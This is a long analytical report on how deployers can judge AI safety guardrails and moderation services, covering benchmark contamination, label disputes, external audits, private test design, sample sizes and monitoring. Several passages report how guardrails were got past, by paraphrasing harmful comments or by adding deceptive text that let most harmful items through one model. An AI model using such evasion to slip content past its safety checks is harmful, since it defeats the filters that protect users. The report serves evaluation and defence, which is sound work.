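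The public and novel prompts differ in composition. Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, apparently because it includes 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts that the results leave out. The category counts fit a total of 1,445 and imply that the public group has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Only ten of the novel prompts are harmless, so letting harmless messages through raises a permissive guardrail's accuracy much more in the public group. This accounts for most of the gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy falls by 26 points overall but differs by only about three on harmful prompts. It does not explain the gap for Qwen3Guard, which flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts but between 29% and 36% of the harmful novel ones, depending on how it classified the ten harmless novel prompts.

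The sample is small, but chance doesn't explain a fall of this size. Young puts the margin of error for the novel prompts at ±8.2 points, far less than Qwen3Guard's gap of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's gap of 6.5 points is within that margin, so it could be zero. A bigger worry is that one person designed the prompts and 75 of the 135 harmful ones belong to two categories, so they are less varied than 135 prompts from many users would be.

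The novel prompts are probably also harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the novel ones as requiring the guardrail to infer intent from context. A guardrail could fail at that even if it had never seen the public prompts. The ten guardrails together also misjudged more than half of the public jailbreaks, even though these had been published and some had been circulating since 2022.

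A guardrail can score well because it was trained on a type of attack, even if the test prompts themselves were not in its training data. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard has a separate harm category for attempts to override a model's instructions, the Granite Guardian models also cover jailbreaks, and WildGuard's makers generated thousands of them for training. The makers of these models supplied the three guardrails that did best on the public prompts. Llama Guard 3 did badly, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Much of the spread in the public scores may therefore come from whether a maker chose to train for jailbreaks, which is legitimate.

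Label rules could explain another part of the gap. All ten prompts in Young's boundary-case category count as harmful, although one of the printed examples is an ordinary question about household safety. Many policies would also allow several of the examples from other categories. Young reports a high chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 between annotators, but this only shows that they applied the same rule, and a guardrail's maker may have used a different one. For Qwen3Guard to do as well on the novel prompts as on the public ones, 83 of the 145 labels would have to change in its favour. That much disagreement seems unlikely, but a smaller amount could still explain a good part of the gap.

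Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases where the verdict depends on context, as it does for many of Young's novel prompts. Young's description of how the software read the model's output mentions only "safe" and "unsafe". If the software counted "controversial" as safe, or as no verdict, part of the fall came from the scoring. In a later comparison of 14 guardrails, described below, treating this label differently changed a smaller Qwen3Guard model's recall by 37 points.

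Some other errors also came from replies that were not verdicts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the user instead of judging the prompt in 11.1% of cases, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Young rightly treats this as a serious fault in a guardrail, but it differs from failing to recognise harm, and accuracy counts both as errors.

Young recommends giving priority to guardrails with small gaps, but the estimates in the table are evidence against using the gap alone. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged about half of the harmful prompts in both groups and handled only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would also have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B did better than the rest on the harmful novel prompts, but they beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by only four to six points, and both get about a third of harmless messages wrong.

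### What the training record would settle

Four explanations remain after these checks: harder prompts, training for jailbreaks, label rules and contamination. All four predict that a guardrail with a high public score will do worse on Young's novel prompts, so the scores alone cannot show which of them apply. A good record of training would rule some of them out.

If the Qwen team listed its datasets with their dates, a reader could see whether JailbreakBench or the two jailbreak collections were among them. If the team also published the seed examples for its synthetic prompts, the reader could check whether any closely resembled the test items. Contamination would be a much less likely explanation if neither check found anything. If there was overlap, the team could remove the affected items and recalculate the public score.

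*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) introduces a guardrail called Tri-Guard, whose developers checked for test items in their training data by searching it for word sequences from two test sets. Single words and short phrases often matched, as in any two English texts, but no sequence of ten or more words did. This is good evidence against copied test items, though such a search would miss paraphrases. The search also requires the training data, and outsiders have no equivalent. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing method of detecting contamination is reliable in all settings.

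WildGuard's training set is public, so anyone can search it for the 800 harmful public prompts and help test whether a gap in accuracy indicates contamination. WildGuard's accuracy fell by 45.6 points on Young's novel prompts, not much less than Qwen3Guard's. If the search found few or none of the public prompts, that would suggest that a gap this large can arise without copied items, and it would weaken the suspicion against Qwen3Guard. Young does not report such a search.

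Even a complete training record would not show whether the novel prompts are harder or whether their labels are fair. To judge whether the labels are fair, a deployer needs the definitions of the harm categories.

### Tests that leave out whole datasets

Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, has shown that a large gap can appear when the classifier has seen none of the harmful test prompts. Fomin assembled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on them. These classifiers differ from ordinary guardrails in that they read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt and learn which patterns of activity go with malicious prompts.

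Fomin then tested the classifiers in two ways. In the usual method, some prompts from every dataset go into training and others from the same datasets go into the test. In the stricter method, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on the one left out, and the experiment repeats this for each dataset in turn. (Fomin merged two similar datasets for this purpose, which left 17.)

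With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across four language models, the difference between the methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a scale of 100. It also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

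Fomin found that about a tenth of the prompts appeared in more than one dataset, but all of these were harmless, so copied attacks cannot explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A second classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets used in the stricter test contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also identifies the right answer. But Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. The gap did not disappear in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed almost nothing.

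A guardrail's benchmark score can overstate its performance even when its maker has kept every test item out of training. This happens when the training and test items come from the same collections. To detect it, a deployer needs to know which collections the training data came from, not just that the maker removed the test items.

The size of the effect in commercial guardrails remains uncertain. Fomin's classifiers are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, and they learned to detect both attacks on AI systems and harmful requests. The gaps in Fomin's study were also smaller than Qwen3Guard's drop in Young's study, although the two studies use different measures. A deployer cannot repeat the experiment on a finished guardrail, because leaving out a dataset means retraining the model. Without the training record, the deployer also cannot tell which datasets the maker left out.

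Fresh data from a private source are an alternative. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes test sets for six new kinds of threat, taken mainly from a live service's traffic. The researchers set aside the examples that guided their own training before they drew the test items, and they state that these items were new to every guardrail in the comparison, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3. That claim is plausible for private traffic, whatever other makers disclose about their training data. The researchers still use six public benchmarks to check that their guardrail keeps its general abilities as they update it.

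### A ranking of 14 guardrails

Most comparisons still use public data alone. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guardrails on 79,331 samples from HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails, and ranked them by recall. A Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion parameters came first with 83.97%. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety reached 77.25% and WildGuard 73.83%. Two of the largest models did much worse. Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) reached 33.32%, and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) reached 24.86%.

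Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guardrails are not safer. Their data support this in that they show no clear relationship between size and recall. The data do not support the "inverse correlation" that the paper's discussion mentions, because the measured correlation is slightly positive (0.21) and could easily be due to chance.

Qwen3Guard ranks first on recall only if its "controversial" label counts as unsafe. If the label counts as safe, recall drops to 46.75% and the model ranks tenth, while precision rises from 68.79% to 89.12%. When the label counts as unsafe, the model flags about 46% of the samples labelled safe, and recall doesn't measure these false alarms. On F1, which takes them into account, Nemotron Safety is slightly ahead.

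The benchmark's labels are another problem. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the samples and all of the safe ones, and its labels come from Google's Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues treat a sample as unsafe if its highest toxicity score is above 0.5. Their counts at other thresholds show that more than half of the RealToxicityPrompts samples score between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small change in the cut-off would relabel thousands of samples. The scores also average the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation. If the guardrails were given only the prompts, as the paper's list of limitations suggests, each label depends partly on text they were not given.

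The ranking therefore largely measures agreement with another classifier about toxic language, which favours guardrails whose policies cover such language. Qwen3Guard's policy includes offensive language, insults and threats, and Nemotron Safety has separate categories for threats and profanity. Llama Guard 4 flagged 81% of the violent samples but only 12% of the profane ones. The 12% figure is important for a bank that wants to keep swearing out of its help desk, but may not matter to a service for novelists.

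Whether any of the 14 models trained on the four sources is a separate question. Harsh and colleagues do not address it, and training overlap is not among the limitations they list. The place of each guardrail in the ranking is therefore only as trustworthy as the maker's own record allows:

- Qwen3Guard's first place cannot be judged, because the Qwen team does not name its data sources.
- Anyone can check WildGuard's third place by searching its training set for the test samples.
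- MD-Judge, in fourth place, also appeared with training data in the survey from the Columbia Convening. A deployer would have to confirm that those data belong to the version in this test.
- For the other 11, the deployer has to go through each maker's documents. Until then there is no basis for calling their places either sound or inflated.

BeaverTails is worth checking in that search. Harsh and colleagues started from 27,186 of its samples and do not say whether these come from the training or the test part. IBM's researchers used 3,021 BeaverTails items to test Granite Guardian. The two numbers add up to 30,207, and 3,021 is almost exactly a tenth of that. This looks like a standard 90/10 split between training and test data, so Harsh and colleagues may have tested the guardrails on data that the publishers of BeaverTails intended for training.

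This would not by itself explain Qwen3Guard's lead. The model also has the highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts alone, at 80% against 73% for Nemotron Safety. HarmBench hardly affects the result, since it supplies only 103 samples and the top five guardrails all flagged at least 99% of them. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3Guard flagged 54.55% of the 154 samples, while the other four flagged all of them. For a deployer worried about that kind of request, this would be a serious weakness that the overall ranking does not show.

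### A comparison made with a guardrail supplier

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA", which supplies several of the guardrails tested. The benchmark covers specialist guardrails, OpenAI's moderation service and two general language models instructed to act as guardrails. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently, but it does not explain what NVIDIA contributed or who chose the test sets. A deployer considering an NVIDIA guardrail therefore has good reason to look for a second comparison, although none of this is evidence of bias.

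Artificial Analysis is otherwise open about the benchmark's method. It publishes the instructions it gave each model and reports missed harm and false alarms separately. It also measures how long each guardrail takes, which matters to a deployer because the guardrail can delay every answer.

All 7,232 prompts come from three public test sets released in 2023 and 2024: 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, which checks whether a guardrail wrongly flags harmless questions that contain alarming words. Makers of newer guardrails could have trained on any of these sets, and Artificial Analysis does not discuss this. WildGuard is also scored partly on a test set that its makers wrote.

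The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets, so one XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of one ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis weights the sets equally to stop ToxicChat from dominating, but ToxicChat is the only set of real user messages, about 7% of them toxic. A deployer whose traffic resembles ToxicChat would do better to look at the ToxicChat score alone.

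Artificial Analysis converts every answer to "safe" or "unsafe" but doesn't say which it uses for Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. For guardrails that need a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy and used it on all three sets. The results for these models therefore measure both how well that policy matches the sets' labels and how well the model applies it.

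Test sets and guardrails are often based on different definitions of harm. The Qwen team found that WildGuard's verdicts fit the labels in Aegis well, where it scored 89.4, but were too strict for OpenAI's moderation test set, where it scored 72.1. In an extreme case, the team's own Chinese test on politically sensitive topics, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 on prompts in strict mode and the best rival scored 48.3. Qwen3Guard may be much better at this task, but the same team defined the category, trained the model on it and built the test.

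One way to deal with conflicting labels is to combine several datasets and relabel them, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) does in GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. Several language models check the labels, and people settle disputes. Relabeling makes the test more consistent, but it doesn't change whether a guardrail was trained on the same texts. GuardZoo takes 6,939 samples from WildGuardMix, the collection released with the guardrail WildGuard. Since WildGuard's test set has only about 1,725 items, some of those samples apparently come from its training set. Readers can spot this overlap because WildGuard's data are public, but they would miss the same overlap for a guardrail whose training data are secret.

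Contamination and familiar style tend to raise a public score and rarely lower it. A poor result is therefore more useful to a deployer than a good one, as long as the test's labels fit the deployer's policy. If a guardrail misses many well-known examples of a harm the deployer cares about, the deployer has little reason to expect it to do better on unfamiliar ones. Deployers can therefore use public scores for single harm categories to cut a long list of guardrails to a few candidates. If two of those candidates score 85% and 81%, the difference is not a good reason to prefer the first.

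## How much can a deployer learn by testing a guardrail from outside?

A deployer that has narrowed the choice to a few guardrails can test them on its own cases. This is the strongest reply to complaints about missing documentation, because a test directly measures how a guardrail behaves, which training data indicate only indirectly. Several research teams have found serious faults this way without access to any training data.

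### Audits of closed moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. They used four public datasets that mix hate speech with harmless text about the same groups of people. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs.

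Accuracy ranged from 59.8% for Microsoft on ToxiGen to 92.2% for Amazon on Civil Comments. About half of the items were hateful, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table shows the errors on one dataset of implicit hate speech and one of explicit hate speech.

| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged |
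|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% or about 54% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective API | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The entry for OpenAI has two values because the paper's printed figure of 33.2% doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy in the same row. On a balanced dataset, that accuracy implies that the service missed about 54% of the hate.

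Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate but flagged almost no harmless text. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

To look for causes, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of marginalised and dominant groups in thousands of sentences, estimated how much each word contributed to a score, and read about 2,000 of the errors. The services relied heavily on words that name a group. Using "gay" instead of the dominant group's term raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This reliance helps to explain why the services missed hate that names no group, and why they flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful statements) and slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The researchers also judged that 7% to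 12% of the supposedly missed items had been wrongly labelled as hateful, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower.

Knowing where a test dataset came from can help a deployer interpret a guardrail's score. Perspective's area under the ROC curve was 0.97 on Civil Comments but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other datasets. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so there is good reason to suspect that familiarity with the dataset raised the score. Amazon's results were similar, at 0.97 on Civil Comments and 0.73 to 0.79 on the others, but a deployer has no comparable clue to explain the gap.

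Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four closed classifiers: OpenAI's text-moderation-007, Perspective, and services from Google and Clarifai. They used English comments from Jigsaw's toxicity data and 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit, and set the threshold at 0.5. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the Reddit comments, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the ones it had flagged in their original wording. A manual check of 100 harmful comments found that only 16 had become harmless when paraphrased, too few to explain the drop. Translating a sentence into German and back changed few verdicts.

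The two audits reached opposite conclusions about the fairness of OpenAI's service. Achara and Chhabra compared how often each classifier flagged comments about different groups, and found the largest differences for OpenAI and the smallest for Google. The result was similar when they accounted for whether a comment was positive or negative about the group. Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names within otherwise identical sentences and found OpenAI's service the least biased. Swapping names is the better test of bias, because comments about one group may really be toxic more often than comments about another. A classifier that answers at random would also do well on Achara and Chhabra's measure, and Google's results were close to those of their random baseline.

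In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) offer a measure that a deployer can easily reuse. They divide the false positive rate for text about one group by the overall false positive rate. If a guardrail wrongly flags 4% of all harmless messages and 8% of those about disability, the ratio is 2. Across five services, including a hosted Llama Guard, they found that text about seven of nine groups was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged. Text about disability tended to be flagged as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as hate.

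All these services may have changed since they were tested. Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries between March and August 2024 and report that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not document which model version was in use. OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, so that audit tested an older one, as did Achara and Chhabra. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments after about three months and got consistent results, so the services seem fairly stable over short periods.

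### Nineteen guardrails in eight domains

These audits mostly cover hate and toxicity. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on a much wider range of harms in eight domains, including finance, law, education and computer code. They collected more than 150 policy documents and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that break each rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same topic. The resulting public benchmark has more than 100,000 items, and the team presented it at the NeurIPS conference as *PolyGuard* (2025).

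The table gives F1 scores for six of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | Online communities | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 70.5 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 74.3 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
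| OpenAI omni-moderation | 20.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 59.1 |
| Azure Content Safety | 16.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

About half of the items are harmful, so a rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. No deployer could use such a rule, but none of the 19 guardrails reached that figure on code, and only one did on the EU AI Act. Llama Guard 3 1B had a recall between 44% and 53% in every domain, about what a coin toss would give. Its average F1 was higher than the 8B version's (48.5 against 42.3), which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that small guardrails can do better than large ones. This is weak evidence, since a coin toss would also have beaten the 8B version.

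Scores also vary between harms within one domain. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all guardrails was 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. A guardrail's scores generally had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across categories.

Some low scores reflect a guardrail's scope more than how well it detects harm. ShieldGemma 2B scored zero on finance, but Google gave it only four harm categories. It would still let the harmful requests through if a bank used it. Some labels may also be wrong, because the models that wrote the items were told to make each one break or respect a rule and may sometimes have failed.

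The attacks in this study are the best argument for testing. Kang and colleagues added deceptive text to harmful items that five of the strongest guardrails had all flagged. Granite Guardian 5B then let through 92.8% of them on average, while WildGuard let through 19.8%. Both makers disclose that they trained their guardrails to recognise jailbreaks, so a deployer would not have predicted such a gap from the documentation alone.

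### How to build a private test

None of these tests uses the deployer's own traffic. To build one that does, the deployer first draws a random sample of recent messages and removes personal details. The sample should include whole conversations if the guardrail will see them in use. Kang and colleagues found that 13 of 14 guardrails scored higher on conversations about cybersecurity than on single messages, so a test using only single messages could mislead. A sample of real traffic will also contain local content, which general moderation models may not suit, according to *Overview of Guardrails*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech.

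A random sample will include very few harmful messages. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, collecting 200 examples would require half a million prompts. The deployer therefore has to add messages that users or staff have reported, messages that any of several guardrails flagged, and examples written for the test. If all the additions came from messages the current guardrail flagged, the test would contain only harms it can already detect. The deployer can check for this later if it records where each item came from.

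Next, the deployer writes label rules that define each category and settle common borderline cases. A pharmacy might allow questions about the maximum safe dose of a medicine but not about a lethal dose. These rules should follow the deployer's own policy, even where it differs from that of the guardrail's maker.

Two people then label the items independently and resolve their disagreements. A useful model is the procedure used by Hartmann and colleagues, in which two coders worked through the first tenth of the errors together, labelled the next tenth separately and discussed the differences, then measured their agreement on another tenth. Their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6, even though they had left out the items that either coder was unsure about. Such disagreement limits what a test can show. If a tenth of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect guardrail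 will appear to have a recall of only 90%.

The deployer should keep the finished test set unpublished, so it cannot end up in training data collected from the web. With a hosted guardrail, the maker receives every test item, so the deployer should also check whether the contract allows the maker to train on submitted text.

Finally, the deployer reports recall and the false positive rate for each category and language, with the number of test items behind each figure. The report should also record the threshold, the guardrail's version and the date, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

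### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a deployer wants to know whether one guardrail catches 90% of the harmful messages in a category and another only 80%. A standard formula for the number of harmful items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the calculation is

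7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

The deployer therefore needs about 200 harmful items. Both guardrails can judge the same items, and fewer are enough if the guardrails tend to miss the same ones. Checking one guardrail against a fixed standard of 80% recall takes about 110 items if its true recall is 90%. Smaller differences take many more items to detect, with about 680 needed to tell 85% from 90%.

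These numbers apply to one category in one language. Ten categories require 2,000 harmful items, and ten categories in five languages require 10,000. If two people each label all 10,000 items at 30 seconds per label, the labeling takes about 170 hours in total. That excludes the time needed to find examples and to label the harmless items used to measure false alarms. Comparing guardrails in all 50 combinations of category and language would also produce two or three differences by chance on average, even if the guardrails were equally good.

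A small company could instead test three categories in two languages, which takes 1,200 harmful items and about 20 hours of labelling. Using 50 items per category would reduce the labelling, but a measured recall of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

Training documentation, such as the language shares for Qwen3Guard, helps to decide which of the 50 combinations to test first.

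### Can outsiders detect contamination?

A private test avoids the problem of contamination because the deployer knows that the items are new. A deployer may still want to know whether a guardrail's high public score is genuine. Membership inference is a family of methods for working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It relies on the tendency of models to be more confident about texts they have seen. For a text of n tokens, the simplest version calculates the average log-likelihood,

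L = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

and treats the text as a likely training item if L is above some cut-off. The tester therefore needs the probability that the model assigns to every token in the text. A deployer can usually obtain these probabilities from an open-weight guardrail, but moderation services generally return only a verdict or a score for each category.

Full access to a model's weights also allows tests that use its internal activity. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes these as typically stronger than tests based on outputs, while *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) considers output-based tests nearly as effective. If a guardrail's maker trained it to predict only the verdict, the likelihood it assigns to the request itself may reveal little about the safety training. The tester can instead look at how confident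 the model is in its verdict, but a good guardrail is confident about most clear cases, whether or not it saw them in training.

The main source of unreliability is the cut-off. To set it, the tester needs texts that resemble the suspected training items but were certainly not in the training data. Without a training record, only texts written after the model's release are certain to qualify, and these may differ from the benchmark in subject and style. The test may then detect that difference instead of contamination. Even a well-chosen cut-off produces false alarms. If the test wrongly identifies 5% of unseen texts as training items, it will misidentify about 50 prompts in a benchmark of 1,000 that the guardrail never saw.

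If a service returns only labels, a deployer can't use methods based on probabilities or scores, but a few others remain. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) describes tests that make small changes to an input and check how often the label stays the same, since a model's verdicts may be more stable for items it was trained on. But verdicts are also stable for any plainly harmful request, whether or not the model was trained on it. These tests can also take many queries. Testing 1,000 prompts with 100 altered versions each would take about 28 hours at one query per second, the limit that Hartmann and colleagues list for Perspective.

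*Leaky Students* (2026) describes a test for language models that return one token at a time without probabilities. The tester asks for the next token at many points in a long text and counts how often the model predicts the actual token when none of eight reference models does. A guardrail that returns a single verdict for each message gives the tester only one point to compare, so the method would produce far less data.

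These tests can give a deployer reason to ask the maker questions, but they cannot replace the answers.

### What a test leaves unknown

A test covers only the weaknesses someone thought to look for. Hartmann and colleagues found faults for most of the eight groups they examined, but they tested only in English, as did Achara and Chhabra, so neither study covers German or Hindi. A deployer whose guardrail passes tests on 50 combinations of category and language still has no list of the combinations those tests left out. The maker's record of the training data would at least show where examples were scarce.

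Testing also only sometimes reveals why a guardrail makes errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked hateful text above harmless text fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, but its accuracy was only 61.6%. This suggests that the threshold was too high for this text, which a deployer can correct by lowering it. The sensitivity to the word "gay" is harder to explain from outside. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that most sentences containing the word in training sets are labeled hateful, but they had no way to check. If they are right, the maker has to add harmless examples containing the word and retrain. A deployer who doesn't know the cause could spend weeks adjusting thresholds without solving the problem.

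A test also can't show that a fault will stay fixed. A maker might respond to a complaint by adding the reported examples to the training data. The guardrail would then pass the same test but could still fail on similar messages. A later version can also get worse at detecting one harm while improving overall. Kang and colleagues found that, on Instagram's rules, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 29.4 in the first version to 60.5 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. A deployer can catch such changes by repeating the test and checking live traffic, but only after they have happened.

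### Do guardrails that read a policy need less documentation?

Some guardrails, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the deployer's own policy as input, so the deployer doesn't have to guess how the maker defined each harm. This helps only if the model applies the policy reliably.

So far, such models apply policies only moderately well. In an internal test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model judged 46.3% of items correctly on every policy at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. The base models scored about 32%, so the extra training added 12 to 14 points. The report does not describe the data used for that training, except to say that OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data. A deployer with a policy on either subject therefore depends on what the base model had already learned.

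*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general language models and five policy-reading guardrails on 1,000 conversations. Each model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best, the general model GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent and 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions. It succeeded in only 12.9% when the policies were rewritten around invented concepts, so that it could not rely on prior knowledge. Exact matching understates how well the models judge individual rules. The policies average about 21 rules, and a model that judged each one correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about 53% of the time. The steep drop with invented concepts is more worrying for a deployer whose policy uses unusual terms.

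A guardrail may also ignore the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to read policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard apparently relied heavily on ideas of harm from its training, even when they conflicted with the deployer's policy. A deployer can repeat this test with its own policy in an afternoon, which is a good check before trusting such a guardrail.

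The choice of base model can matter a great deal. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained a Llama model on WildGuard's public data and compared it with WildGuard itself, which uses a Mistral base. Both had an average F1 of 83.2 on ordinary safety benchmarks, but on a test of custom policies, such as bans on financial or tax advice, the Llama version scored 87.1 and WildGuard 60.4. The base model is one likely reason, though the policy may also have appeared differently in their training prompts. They also used only 500 examples to train a version that reasons before it answers. It averaged 86.4 on custom policies, close to its 87.8 with the full training set. Most of that ability probably came from the base model and from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasoning in the training examples.

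Published scores rarely show this kind of difference. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the makers of Llama Guard and the image guardrail LlavaGuard trained and tested each model within a single policy. A deployer who chooses a guardrail that reads a policy as input needs to know less about how the maker defined harm, but more about the base model, any teacher models, and the range of policies used in training.

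## How does missing documentation weaken monitoring in use?

A test before launch measures a guardrail's performance only once. After launch, users change what they ask and how they phrase it, and a hosted guardrail may change too. Deployers use monitoring to detect these changes. Monitoring usually combines five activities, and a record of how the maker trained the guardrail would help with all of them.

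| Activity | What the deployer learns from it | What training documentation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting flags by day and category | Whether the share of flagged traffic has moved | Which languages, topics and media the guardrail can judge at all |
| Handling appeals | Which harmless messages the guardrail blocked | The label rules, which separate mistakes from intended strictness |
| Human review of samples | Errors in both directions, including missed harm | Where training examples were scarce, so reviewers can look there first |
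| Drift alarms | Whether traffic has moved away from a reference | The reference itself |
| Incident review | Why a particular failure happened | Evidence for or against each possible cause |

A falling flag count, for example, can mean that users are sending less harmful content or that the guardrail cannot detect harm in what they now send. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, an image sent without text scores 0 in the harm categories that cover only text, such as harassment. If users start posting screenshots of insults instead of typing them, the harassment count drops while the harassment continues. OpenAI documents this limit, so a deployer can leave images out of the trend. The count could also fall if users switched to a language with almost no training examples, but a deployer would not know to correct for this unless the guardrail's maker had reported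 the shortage.

### Missed harm does not show up in the counts

Suppose a guardrail with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million prompts a day, of which 0.5% are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

Staff who review the flagged prompts will find that about 29% of them are harmful. They can measure precision this way, but they will not see the 1,000 harmful prompts that passed. Appeals will not reveal those prompts either, because a user whose harmful request went through has no reason to complain. On a public forum, other people may report what the guardrail missed, but nobody else reads a private conversation with a chatbot.

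The daily flag count can even stay the same while the guardrail gets much worse. If recall fell to 60% and the harmful share of traffic rose to 0.67%, the guardrail would still flag about 13,950 prompts, but misses would rise from 1,000 to almost 2,700.

To estimate how many harmful prompts the guardrail misses, someone has to read prompts that it passed. Only about one in a thousand of these is harmful, so finding 30 misses takes some 30,000 prompts, or about 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A count of 30 still has a margin of error of about 36% from chance alone, so the deployer would know only that recall is between 75% and 86%. If reviewers also wrongly mark one harmless prompt in 200 as harmful, they will report about 150 false misses along with the 30 real ones, and someone has to read all 180 again.

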